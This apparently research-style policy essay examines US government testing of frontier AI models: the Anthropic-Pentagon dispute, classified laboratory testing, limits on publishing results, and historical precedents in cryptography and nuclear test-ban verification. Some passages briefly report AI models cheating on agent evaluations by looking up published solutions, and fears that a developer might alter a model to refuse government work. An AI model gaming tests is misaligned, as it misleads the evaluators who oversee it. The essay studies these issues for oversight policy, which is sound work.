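In early 2026 Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was NNSA's partner in nuclear testing. It had also announced a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department under the Genesis Mission, which could have affected work at all 17 laboratories. A dispute over military use, unrelated to testing, put all three arrangements in doubt.

Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to run lethal weapons autonomously or to put Americans under mass surveillance. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic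 refused on 26 February. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* account that the dispute had escalated over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming nuclear missile.

In a social media post on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months to phase the products out. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, then ended the agreement that had made Claude available to all three branches.

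Hegseth also announced that the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which federal rules had defined as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system or use it to spy. The department made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March it ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, or by 2 September.

Hegseth had declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice was narrower, and Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not want a supplier to endanger soldiers by restricting the lawful use of a critical tool. Former officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, replied that Congress had meant the supply chain risk label for companies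 influenced by foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern about relying on a supplier that could refuse its requests. But it could have bought from another company without calling Anthropic a security risk. Amodei also pointed out that the government had threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, which would make sense only if Claude was essential to national security.

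### What the ban did to testing

Trump's order applied to the Energy Department, although the department had no part in the dispute. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Claude was available throughout Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley. In March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The department does not seem to have announced the result.

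Most users can switch to another company's model if theirs is banned. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, though retraining people who relied on the old one takes much longer. Testers have no substitute, because NNSA cannot find out by testing ChatGPT whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. A ban can therefore end a testing programme, even if it only inconveniences a materials scientist.

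Trump's post made no exception for testing, and agencies seem to have treated it very differently. The Commerce centre kept its agreement with Anthropic on updated terms. Two sources told Axios that by April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the NSA belongs to the department that had imposed the designation. NNSA's position is less clear. The ban could explain why Anthropic's system card had no nuclear section by September, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has confirmed this.

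The NSA then lost some of its access for another reason. On 12 June the Commerce Department, alarmed by Amazon's discovery, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to withdraw both models from everyone to comply. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts could no longer use Mythos 5, although the agency might still have had earlier versions. It also cited an official who said the NSA's red teams had lost the model they used to test the security of internal networks. They had obtained it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, and had no separate right to it.

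One department had thus interrupted another's security testing, probably unintentionally. The restrictions ended on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only to government-approved American organisations.

### The court cases and access in December 2026

The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work it considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US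 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its arguments, including that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department did not give the company a required chance to respond. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude.

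| Body | Relationship with Anthropic before the ban | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Contract worth up to $200 million; Claude on classified networks | Exclusion upheld in September; Anthropic seeking a rehearing |
| NSA | Not public | Has used versions of Mythos since April, with an interruption in June |
| Commerce centre | Testing agreement since 2024 | Agreement continued on updated terms |
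| NNSA | Formal partnership for nuclear testing | Not public |
| Livermore | Claude available to about 10,000 staff | Under review in March; result not public |

In this case the government did more to interrupt access than the company did, although people who worry about access usually imagine a company refusing to share its model. The president's order applied to the laboratories despite their nuclear mission and their operation by contractors, and the small Commerce centre appears to have kept its access at least as well as NNSA did. This counts against the view that a security institution is the safer home. It is only one dispute, though, and the centre also suffered from it if the White House really removed Collin Burns as director for having worked at Anthropic.

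Congress could reduce this danger with a fairly small change to the law, by exempting testing from any ban on buying a company's products. The government most needs to test a model when it distrusts the company that made it.

### Whether a customer can be a good judge

The laboratories increasingly rely on the companies whose models they may have to criticise. In 2025, companies offered their services to the government at low prices, hoping that agencies would use them widely. By that August, according to NNSA, the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. A laboratory director with thousands of satisfied users has some reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company that supplies the models, as does a tester who hopes to work there one day.

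The companies benefit too. Axios noted in its November 2024 article revealing NNSA's tests of Claude that AI companies were racing to win government contracts. A partnership with a nuclear agency makes a company look responsible, whatever the tests find. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has dismissed as security theatre Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon.

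There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding to please a company. But the results are secret, so there probably wouldn't be any even if it had happened. The laboratories have some protection from company pressure because their budgets come from Congress and they can buy from several suppliers. People who use a model every day may also notice faults that an occasional tester would miss.

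UK AISI depends on companies for access to their unreleased models but has still published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5. A tester that publishes its results can build a reputation for honesty, and outsiders can notice if it suddenly becomes lenient. A weapons laboratory that tests in secret needs some other check, such as a testing team that has no role in choosing the laboratory's AI suppliers.

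Political pressure could also lead a laboratory to judge a model too harshly. In March 2026 the administration was calling Anthropic a danger to national security. An alarming classified report on Claude would have helped the administration's case, and Anthropic could not have responded because it would not have been allowed to read the report. Such pressure could make other companies wary of sharing their models with testers, particularly if they thought a bad result might be used against them in a contract dispute.

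### Spies and shared networks

Closer ties with companies also create security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that each new partner or cloud connection gives spies another way in. Classified weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the work around them is not. A hacker could steal sensitive data from a poorly secured company without breaking into a laboratory. Chinese hackers have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

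Wentz also worries about escalation. If Chinese hackers broke into a shared research system to steal a company's model weights, American officials might think the hackers were exploring nuclear weapons systems and respond much more strongly than they would to commercial theft. Wentz suggests this prospect could deter some attackers, but it could also make a misunderstanding far more dangerous.

Wentz recommends renewing the law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, and vetting everyone who joins a planned scientific data cloud. The most sensitive data would stay inside the laboratories. These measures are sensible, but the cloud is mainly for science, and most AI testing does not need it. A small testing team with one copy of a model on an isolated network adds much less risk than thousands of researchers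 sharing data with companies.

The hardest choice for testers is whether to hold a model's weights, which would allow the best tests but would also be the most valuable thing for a thief to steal. A weapons laboratory can make a good case that it would guard the weights better than a small civilian office could. Companies would still have to consider the laboratories' security record, including the mishandling of classified data that helped cause the 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos.

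## Whether classified findings can inform regulators and the public

A laboratory could test every new model well and still do little good if nobody outside it could use the results. Companies decide whether to release a model, legislators decide whether to regulate it, and hospitals or banks decide whether to buy it. Most of the people making these decisions have no security clearance, so they depend on what the testers are allowed to tell them.

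### Five routes out of secrecy

An agency can publish a declassified summary. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a report on Chinese AI models as a public text with a classified annex. One finding is that the behaviour and security of these models can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss. Readers can check the public evidence for this but can't tell how much more is in the annex. A summary omits the details readers would need to dispute it, and its writer chooses which doubts to mention.

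Testers can also write an unclassified proxy, which tests a harmless skill that resembles the dangerous one. The DualChem chemistry benchmark works a little like this. A proxy is less accurate than the secret test, because a model could be good at making proteins and poor at making nerve agents. Testers with clearances could reduce this problem by giving ten models both tests and publishing how closely the scores agree. Outsiders could then use the proxy to judge another model, at least until developers began training models to do well on it.

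A regulator can employ advisers with clearances to review the evidence, but they can pass on only their conclusions, so their colleagues have to trust them. Closed briefings to Congress have a similar weakness. Members need no clearance to hear secrets, but their staff do, and a member who learns something alarming usually can't repeat it to voters or an independent expert.

Finally, experts can build their findings into a tool, such as Anthropic's nuclear classifier or an encryption standard, without revealing the reasons behind them. Anyone can use such a tool, but people who don't know why it works may not notice when it is wrong.

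### A regulator that used the weapons laboratories

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1964 and 1965 scientists at Brookhaven updated an old estimate of the worst possible reactor accident. The new estimate was much worse, partly because reactors had become bigger, and the commission did not release it until 1973, when critics threatened to sue. In hearings that began in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, some experts from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules it was defending.

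Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, while a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over the laboratories and the promotion of nuclear power. Because the NRC had no laboratories of its own, the law required the other agency to do research for it on request and the NRC to pay for that research.

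Sandia, a weapons laboratory, became one of the NRC's main contractors. It led the technical work on a study of severe accidents at five nuclear power stations. The NRC published a draft in 1987, and reviewers criticised how the study had collected and combined experts' opinions. Sandia and its partners redid much of the work for the final version, published in 1990. The NRC then used that version to help decide which safety rules mattered most.

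The NRC could invite this criticism because reactor accidents involve few secrets. An earlier risk study, begun by the old commission, shows how useful outside criticism can be. In 1978, an independent review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties and that its summary described its contents poorly. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

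Studies of attacks on reactors are more like the secret part of AI testing. After September 2001 the NRC had national laboratories, including Sandia, study what would happen if an airliner hit a nuclear power station, and it classified the results. In 2009 it published a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess such a crash. The rule is public, but only people the NRC has approved may see the details of the aircraft that designers must assume. A classified finding can therefore lead to a public rule, although outsiders can't judge whether the rule is strict enough.

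Congress also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a second opinion on the pools where power stations store used fuel. A panel with clearances delivered a classified report in 2004. It then argued with the NRC for months about what the public version could contain before that version came out in 2005. The panel complained that the NRC had not given it all the information it needed. Even so, the public learned that independent experts considered a fire in a drained pool a real danger.

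The NRC is a good precedent for a civilian AI regulator that buys tests from the weapons laboratories. Section 3117 already lets outside agencies buy such tests at full cost, but it gives the laboratories' nuclear work priority. The NRC had a stronger legal claim on the laboratories' help, and its own engineers could judge the work. A regulator with money for tests but no experts would have to accept whatever the laboratory told it.

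### The NSA's advice on encryption

The United States has argued before about whether the NSA should set security standards for civilians. In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that put the NSA's director in charge of protecting sensitive government computers, including many that held no classified information. Members of Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency so much influence over civilian information. Officials had also begun asking private database companies about limiting what foreign customers could see.

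The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, responsible for standards for unclassified federal computers. The bureau could ask the NSA for technical advice. But the NSA had far more money and cryptographers, and in 1989 the two agencies set up a joint working group with equal numbers from each. Congressional auditors warned that this could give the NSA more influence than lawmakers had intended.

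The bureau had already relied on the NSA for the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which it published in 1977 and which banks used for decades. IBM designed the cipher. The NSA advised on its S-boxes, which are tables that scramble the data, and on its key, the secret number that unlocks a message. The key ended up only 56 bits long. Critics suspected the NSA of weakening both the tables and the key so that it could read people's messages. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported, in an unclassified summary of its investigation, that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but outsiders could not check this.

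Outside cryptographers took more than a decade to find out that the S-boxes were good. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack on ciphers that compares how pairs of similar messages are encrypted. DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had known of the attack in 1974 and chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. They had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because the attack would have worked against many other ciphers.

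The NSA's secret knowledge made DES stronger against a clever attack, but the short key the agency had accepted left DES weak against simple guessing. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key would have been 256 times (2^8) as hard to guess as DES's 56-bit key. At the same speed, finding it could have taken 20 months.

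Dual_EC_DRBG was much worse. It generates the random numbers that encryption needs, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006 on the NSA's advice. It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and the standard did not explain where they came from. At each step, the generator uses a secret number *s* to compute *s*Q, which produces its output, and *s*P, which produces the next secret number.

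Anyone who chose the points so that P = *d*Q, and kept the number *d*, could break the generator. The output leaves out only 16 bits of *s*Q, so a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying the right one by *d* gives *d* × *s*Q = *s*P, which yields the next secret number and everything the generator produces after it. Someone without *d* could not feasibly compute *s*P from *s*Q.

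Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later removed it. By then intruders had exploited the same idea. In 2015 the network company Juniper found that they had altered its firewalls, and researchers worked out that they had replaced Q with a point of their own.

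The NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so its advice can serve either purpose. With DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, a civilian agency published a result it could not explain, and only independent researchers could show which advice was good. An outside panel that reviewed NIST's work in 2014 concluded that NIST may ask the NSA for advice but must be able to assess and reject it. The Commerce centre would need the same ability if the NSA told it a model was safe, or too dangerous to release.

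### The aluminium tubes

Secret expertise can also be right but have too little effect on public debate. In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of very strong aluminium. CIA analysts thought the tubes were meant to be rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs.

The Department of Energy had the government's best centrifuge experts, some of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They doubted from the beginning that Iraq's tubes were meant for centrifuges. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for an efficient centrifuge, but they matched the dimensions of the 81-millimetre artillery rockets Iraq had made for years. The State Department's intelligence office agreed.

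On 8 September 2002 *The New York Times* described the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. The same day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that they were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. A classified intelligence estimate in early October set out the disagreement. In the public version, released a few days later, the CIA acknowledged that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not reveal that these included the people who knew most about centrifuges.

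The Energy Department's experts could hardly correct the impression themselves, because much of their evidence was classified. David Albright, a physicist who published their doubts that September, said the department had told its staff not to speak to the press. *The Washington Post* covered Albright's findings on an inside page. Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room before voting on the war, but the *Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary.

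The experts were right. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The Energy Department was only partly right, because it joined its experts in rejecting the claim about the tubes but still accepted, on other evidence, the estimate's conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

Publishing the doubts might not have prevented the war. Supporters had other reasons for it, and the invasion went ahead even after the International Atomic Energy Agency publicly told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. But voters and most legislators had to judge the government's most specific nuclear claim without knowing who disagreed with it. The most important fact was that the Energy Department disagreed, and the CIA could have said so, instead of writing "some", without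 revealing anything about how to build a centrifuge.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose the NSA's director designates a model as dangerous and asks the company to withhold it, while specialists at Livermore think the test was flawed. If the White House then announced that "government experts" had found a threat, the public couldn't know that other government experts disagreed.

### The halt to the Commerce centre's reports

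Until June 2026 the Commerce centre was the main source of public government reports on AI models. On 9 June, a week after Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause these reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s account, identifies one of these officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The centre was to continue testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

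The *Journal*'s unnamed sources linked the instruction to a growing fear that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rivalry may have mattered too. The *Journal* described the order as a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman gave no reason, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

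Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that advanced models raise security concerns, but argued that open findings help other researchers and companies. The letter's best example is the centre's work on DeepSeek, in which it warned American businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company's models. Budd asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research.

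The centre published at least two more reports that summer despite the halt, both about Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so it probably came out later. It compares GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, with named American models and gives their scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

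The second report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), did not name the American models it compared with Kimi K3. The centre wrote it with UK AISI and released it on 23 July. It found that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the American models did so in about 20.

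Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the unnamed American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. The American average is well above the top score in the earlier report, 57.2%. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21.4% to 24%, so the test had probably changed. Readers could still learn that the best American models had become much better at hacking, but not which models these were.

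A wish to avoid publicity about American models, perhaps because companies share them voluntarily, explains this pattern better than fear of misuse does. Each report stated publicly that a Chinese model would help someone develop a cyberattack without refusing, and one of these models was already free to download. That information is more useful to a criminal than the name of an American model with safeguards, whose owner can close the criminal's account. The public evidence does not show which motive mattered more.

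The July reports also left out propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject that has little to do with national secrets. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August to ask why the centre had stopped publishing information on it (Khanna, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and the model's resistance to hijacking, but not political censorship. Anyone can ask a chatbot about Tiananmen Square, so it is hard to see what secrecy would protect.

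ABC News reported that by 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some of its work was still reaching the public through a company, Scale, which had published DualChem in late October through its partnership with the centre. This is better than no publication at all, but it lets a private partner decide what to publish when the government's own testers don't.

### The unpublished framework

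The secrecy covered the rules for testing as well as the results. Officials briefed companies in August on the voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and the White House planned to give the details only to those taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the executive order classifies the cyber benchmark but contains no instruction on whether to publish the framework. It was also unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to models.

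Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the White House that week asking for its current policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

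Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then went to court to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed the request to records of the framework itself, the terms for joining the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for it all.

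On 30 October, the government refused to release any records on its AI testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and claimed they could not release any part of them. The framework turned out to be a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

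The government withheld the framework under three of the Act's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material, such as internal government discussions before a decision. Exemption 5 is a surprising choice for a finished document whose contents officials had explained to outside companies. It is also unclear how a text the government considers classified relates to what those companies heard on 4 August. A judge can read the records in private and order the release of anything the exemptions do not cover, so some of the framework may yet become public.

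There may be good reasons to withhold a few details. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to learn which companies have early copies of the most powerful models. But Axios expected the framework to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against dishonest staff, and publishing most rules of this kind would not help anyone attack a computer.

### What secrecy protects

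The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, so a model may have seen the answers to a published test. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half the questions and can solve 40% of the rest. It will score 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), and a tester who sees only the score will greatly overestimate its ability.

The GLM-5.2 report offers some evidence of this. The centre gave the model a public programming test and an unpublished one of its own.

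| Model | Public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | Unpublished test (PortBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the unpublished one. Its gap with Opus 4.8 grew less, from 12 points to 19. The tests cover different skills and the unpublished one may be harder, so memorised answers probably explain only part of the change. A buyer who relied on public benchmarks could still have been misled, because the developer had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

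Models can cheat in other ways too. In December 2025 CAISI, as the Commerce centre was then called, published a write-up of how models cheat on tests of AI agents. For example, an agent with internet access could look up a published solution. Publishing these methods helps other testers prevent cheating, but it could also give a developer ideas.

Published tests can also guide attackers. Tech Policy Press, which is otherwise very critical of the executive order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A result such as "this model found a flaw in a widely used router" is dangerous to publish until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Several harmless results can add up to a harmful one, as the government argued in 1979 about Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

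Companies have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a company that expects a damaging report might not volunteer its next model for testing. UK AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 and still tests models before release, which suggests that this risk is manageable. But American companies do not write Britain's rules, and an American tester might face more pressure from companies based in its own country.

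Most of these arguments support hiding the questions but not the scores. In its face recognition tests, NIST has for years run companies' software on government photographs that the companies never see, then published each company's results by name. In 2019 it used about 18 million photographs to test 189 algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Black or Asian people as two white people. This finding changed the public debate even though the photographs stayed private. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a similar approach to AI models, which uses exclusive data to grade their performance in selected areas.

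### What the public can know and who should see the rest

How much the government can publish depends more on the kind of finding than on which agency made it.

| Subject | What the government could publish | What it should restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, loss of control, censorship | Methods and results for named models | Questions still in use |
| Hacking | Overall scores and the strength of safeguards | Flaws nobody has fixed, working attacks, the limits of detection |
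| Biology and chemistry | Scores, refusal rates and trials with novices | Answers that supply a missing step in making a weapon |
| Nuclear weapons | That a test took place, and a general verdict | Questions, answers and grades |

A general verdict on a model's nuclear risk would reveal very little about weapons. If NNSA placed each model in one of four categories, from no help to serious help, the category would contain at most two bits of information. Right-or-wrong marks for 100 separate questions could contain 100 bits, and each mark might confirm a particular fact about bomb design. A hostile government could still use the verdict to choose a model, so NNSA should wait until the company has fixed the problem before publishing a bad verdict.

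The centre has already shown how to limit what a grade reveals. Its private biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. Readers can see that GLM-5.2 refuses less often than the American models, but not which of its answers would work.

Someone outside the testing agency must be able to see what remains secret. The first candidate is a regulator, if Congress creates one. It would need its own experts with clearances and the same legal right the NRC has to order work from the laboratories. The cases of DES and Dual_EC_DRBG suggest that it should also be able to ask for a second test and reject the NSA's advice.

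Congress needs regular access too. Tech Policy Press points out that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, whose auditors often examine classified programmes. A yearly audit would cost little and could establish how many models the NSA had tested, whether it had treated companies alike, and how often it had asked a company to delay a release, without disclosing any test questions.

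A small outside panel with clearances, like the one that studied the fuel pools, could check the science. The Federation of American Scientists wants people to judge advanced AI on "verifiable evidence" rather than "institutional faith". Most people will always have to take the secret tests partly on faith, but they could place that faith in several groups that don't answer to the same official. The panel should be free to publish its conclusions, and any public summary should name the agencies that disagree.

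## Whether classified expertise can support international agreements

A foreign government has even less reason than an American voter to trust a secret test result. Yet from 1958 onwards, weapons scientists helped the United States and the Soviet Union negotiate limits on nuclear tests. They kept their weapon designs secret but shared measurements that the other side could check. Governments might need a similar arrangement for AI if they agreed, for example, not to release models that can carry out large cyberattacks.

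### The Geneva conference of 1958

On 1 July 1958 scientists from the West and the Soviet bloc met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret nuclear test. They largely agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans, mainly from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground explosions were harder, because often only seismic waves reach the outside world, and earthquakes make those too. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the experts had data from just one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

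The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, while an earthquake makes it first move down at some of them. Western scientists wanted clear readings from at least five stations. They calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events of one kiloton or more. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The two sides settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 stations on land, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

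The West showed the Soviets its Rainier data and an analysis of more than 200 observations of nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an internal account that the CIA released in 1993, reports that the Soviet delegates gave up several optimistic claims when they saw such evidence. They also accepted foreign observers on some flights over their territory and, in principle, inspections on the ground.

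Many American delegates had suspected that Moscow wanted a ban it could break in secret. Scoville found no evidence of this and predicted that the Soviets would openly abandon a pause in testing rather than risk being caught breaking it. They did so in 1961. The conference had made the pause and formal negotiations possible, but the two sides never agreed on who could order an inspection, and nobody built the network.

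### How Vela improved seismology

In January 1959 American negotiators returned with data from new underground tests, which suggested that the network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero.

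Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its seismic signal 300 times weaker. The Soviets were outraged that the Americans had spent money on ways to cheat. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data, despite their shared scientific training.

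The United States responded with Project Vela, a research programme that the Defense Department began in 1959. Before 1960, basic seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year. An expert panel recommended about $18 million, and the government provided it. Vela supplied about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them abroad, whose records also helped scientists develop the theory of plate tectonics. Sandia National Laboratories wrote recommendations on inspection for the Geneva talks, according to its *Vela Uniform Inspection and Control Recommendations*.

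*Seismograph diplomacy* reports that when the United States shared the seismographs with host countries, it presented the network as an advance in basic seismology and did not disclose the network's full role in surveillance. Scientists everywhere could still use the data to check what governments said about nuclear tests.

By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground nuclear tests as well as American officials had wanted in 1963, but that year's treaty had already left those tests legal. Countries conducted more than 1,500 of them in the three decades after the treaty. In 1996, countries signed a complete ban with a worldwide monitoring system, but it has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

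### Laboratory leaders against test bans

The weapons laboratories had a direct interest in these negotiations because a complete ban would have ended the experiments central to their work. In 1963 Edward Teller of Livermore told the Senate that even the partial treaty would give away the country's future safety. Livermore's director, John Foster, also urged senators to reject it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it on condition that the government continued a vigorous programme of underground tests.

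The National Security Archive lists the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the internal opponents of President Carter's attempt to ban all nuclear tests in the late 1970s. Some of the laboratories' staff disagreed with their leaders. In Physics Today, a physicist with 26 years at Livermore called a complete ban feasible and vital, and wrote that the laboratories bore "a heavy responsibility" for the arms race.

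The laboratories' technical objections could be correct even if their experts were defending their own programmes, which was a reasonable suspicion. Later experiments with chemical explosives confirmed that a cavity muffles an explosion, though by less than Latter's factor of 300. The best protection was to give scientists outside the weapons programme enough data to check each objection. An AI tester whose agency also uses models for hacking would deserve similar scrutiny.

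### A dispute about 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They observed it from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Meanwhile, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The accusations depended on how American analysts converted the strength of a seismic wave into an explosion's yield.

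Richards and Zavales give a formula for each country's main test site, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 467 kilotons, roughly three times the limit. The rock under Nevada is hotter and weakens seismic waves more, so the same explosion produces a smaller magnitude there.

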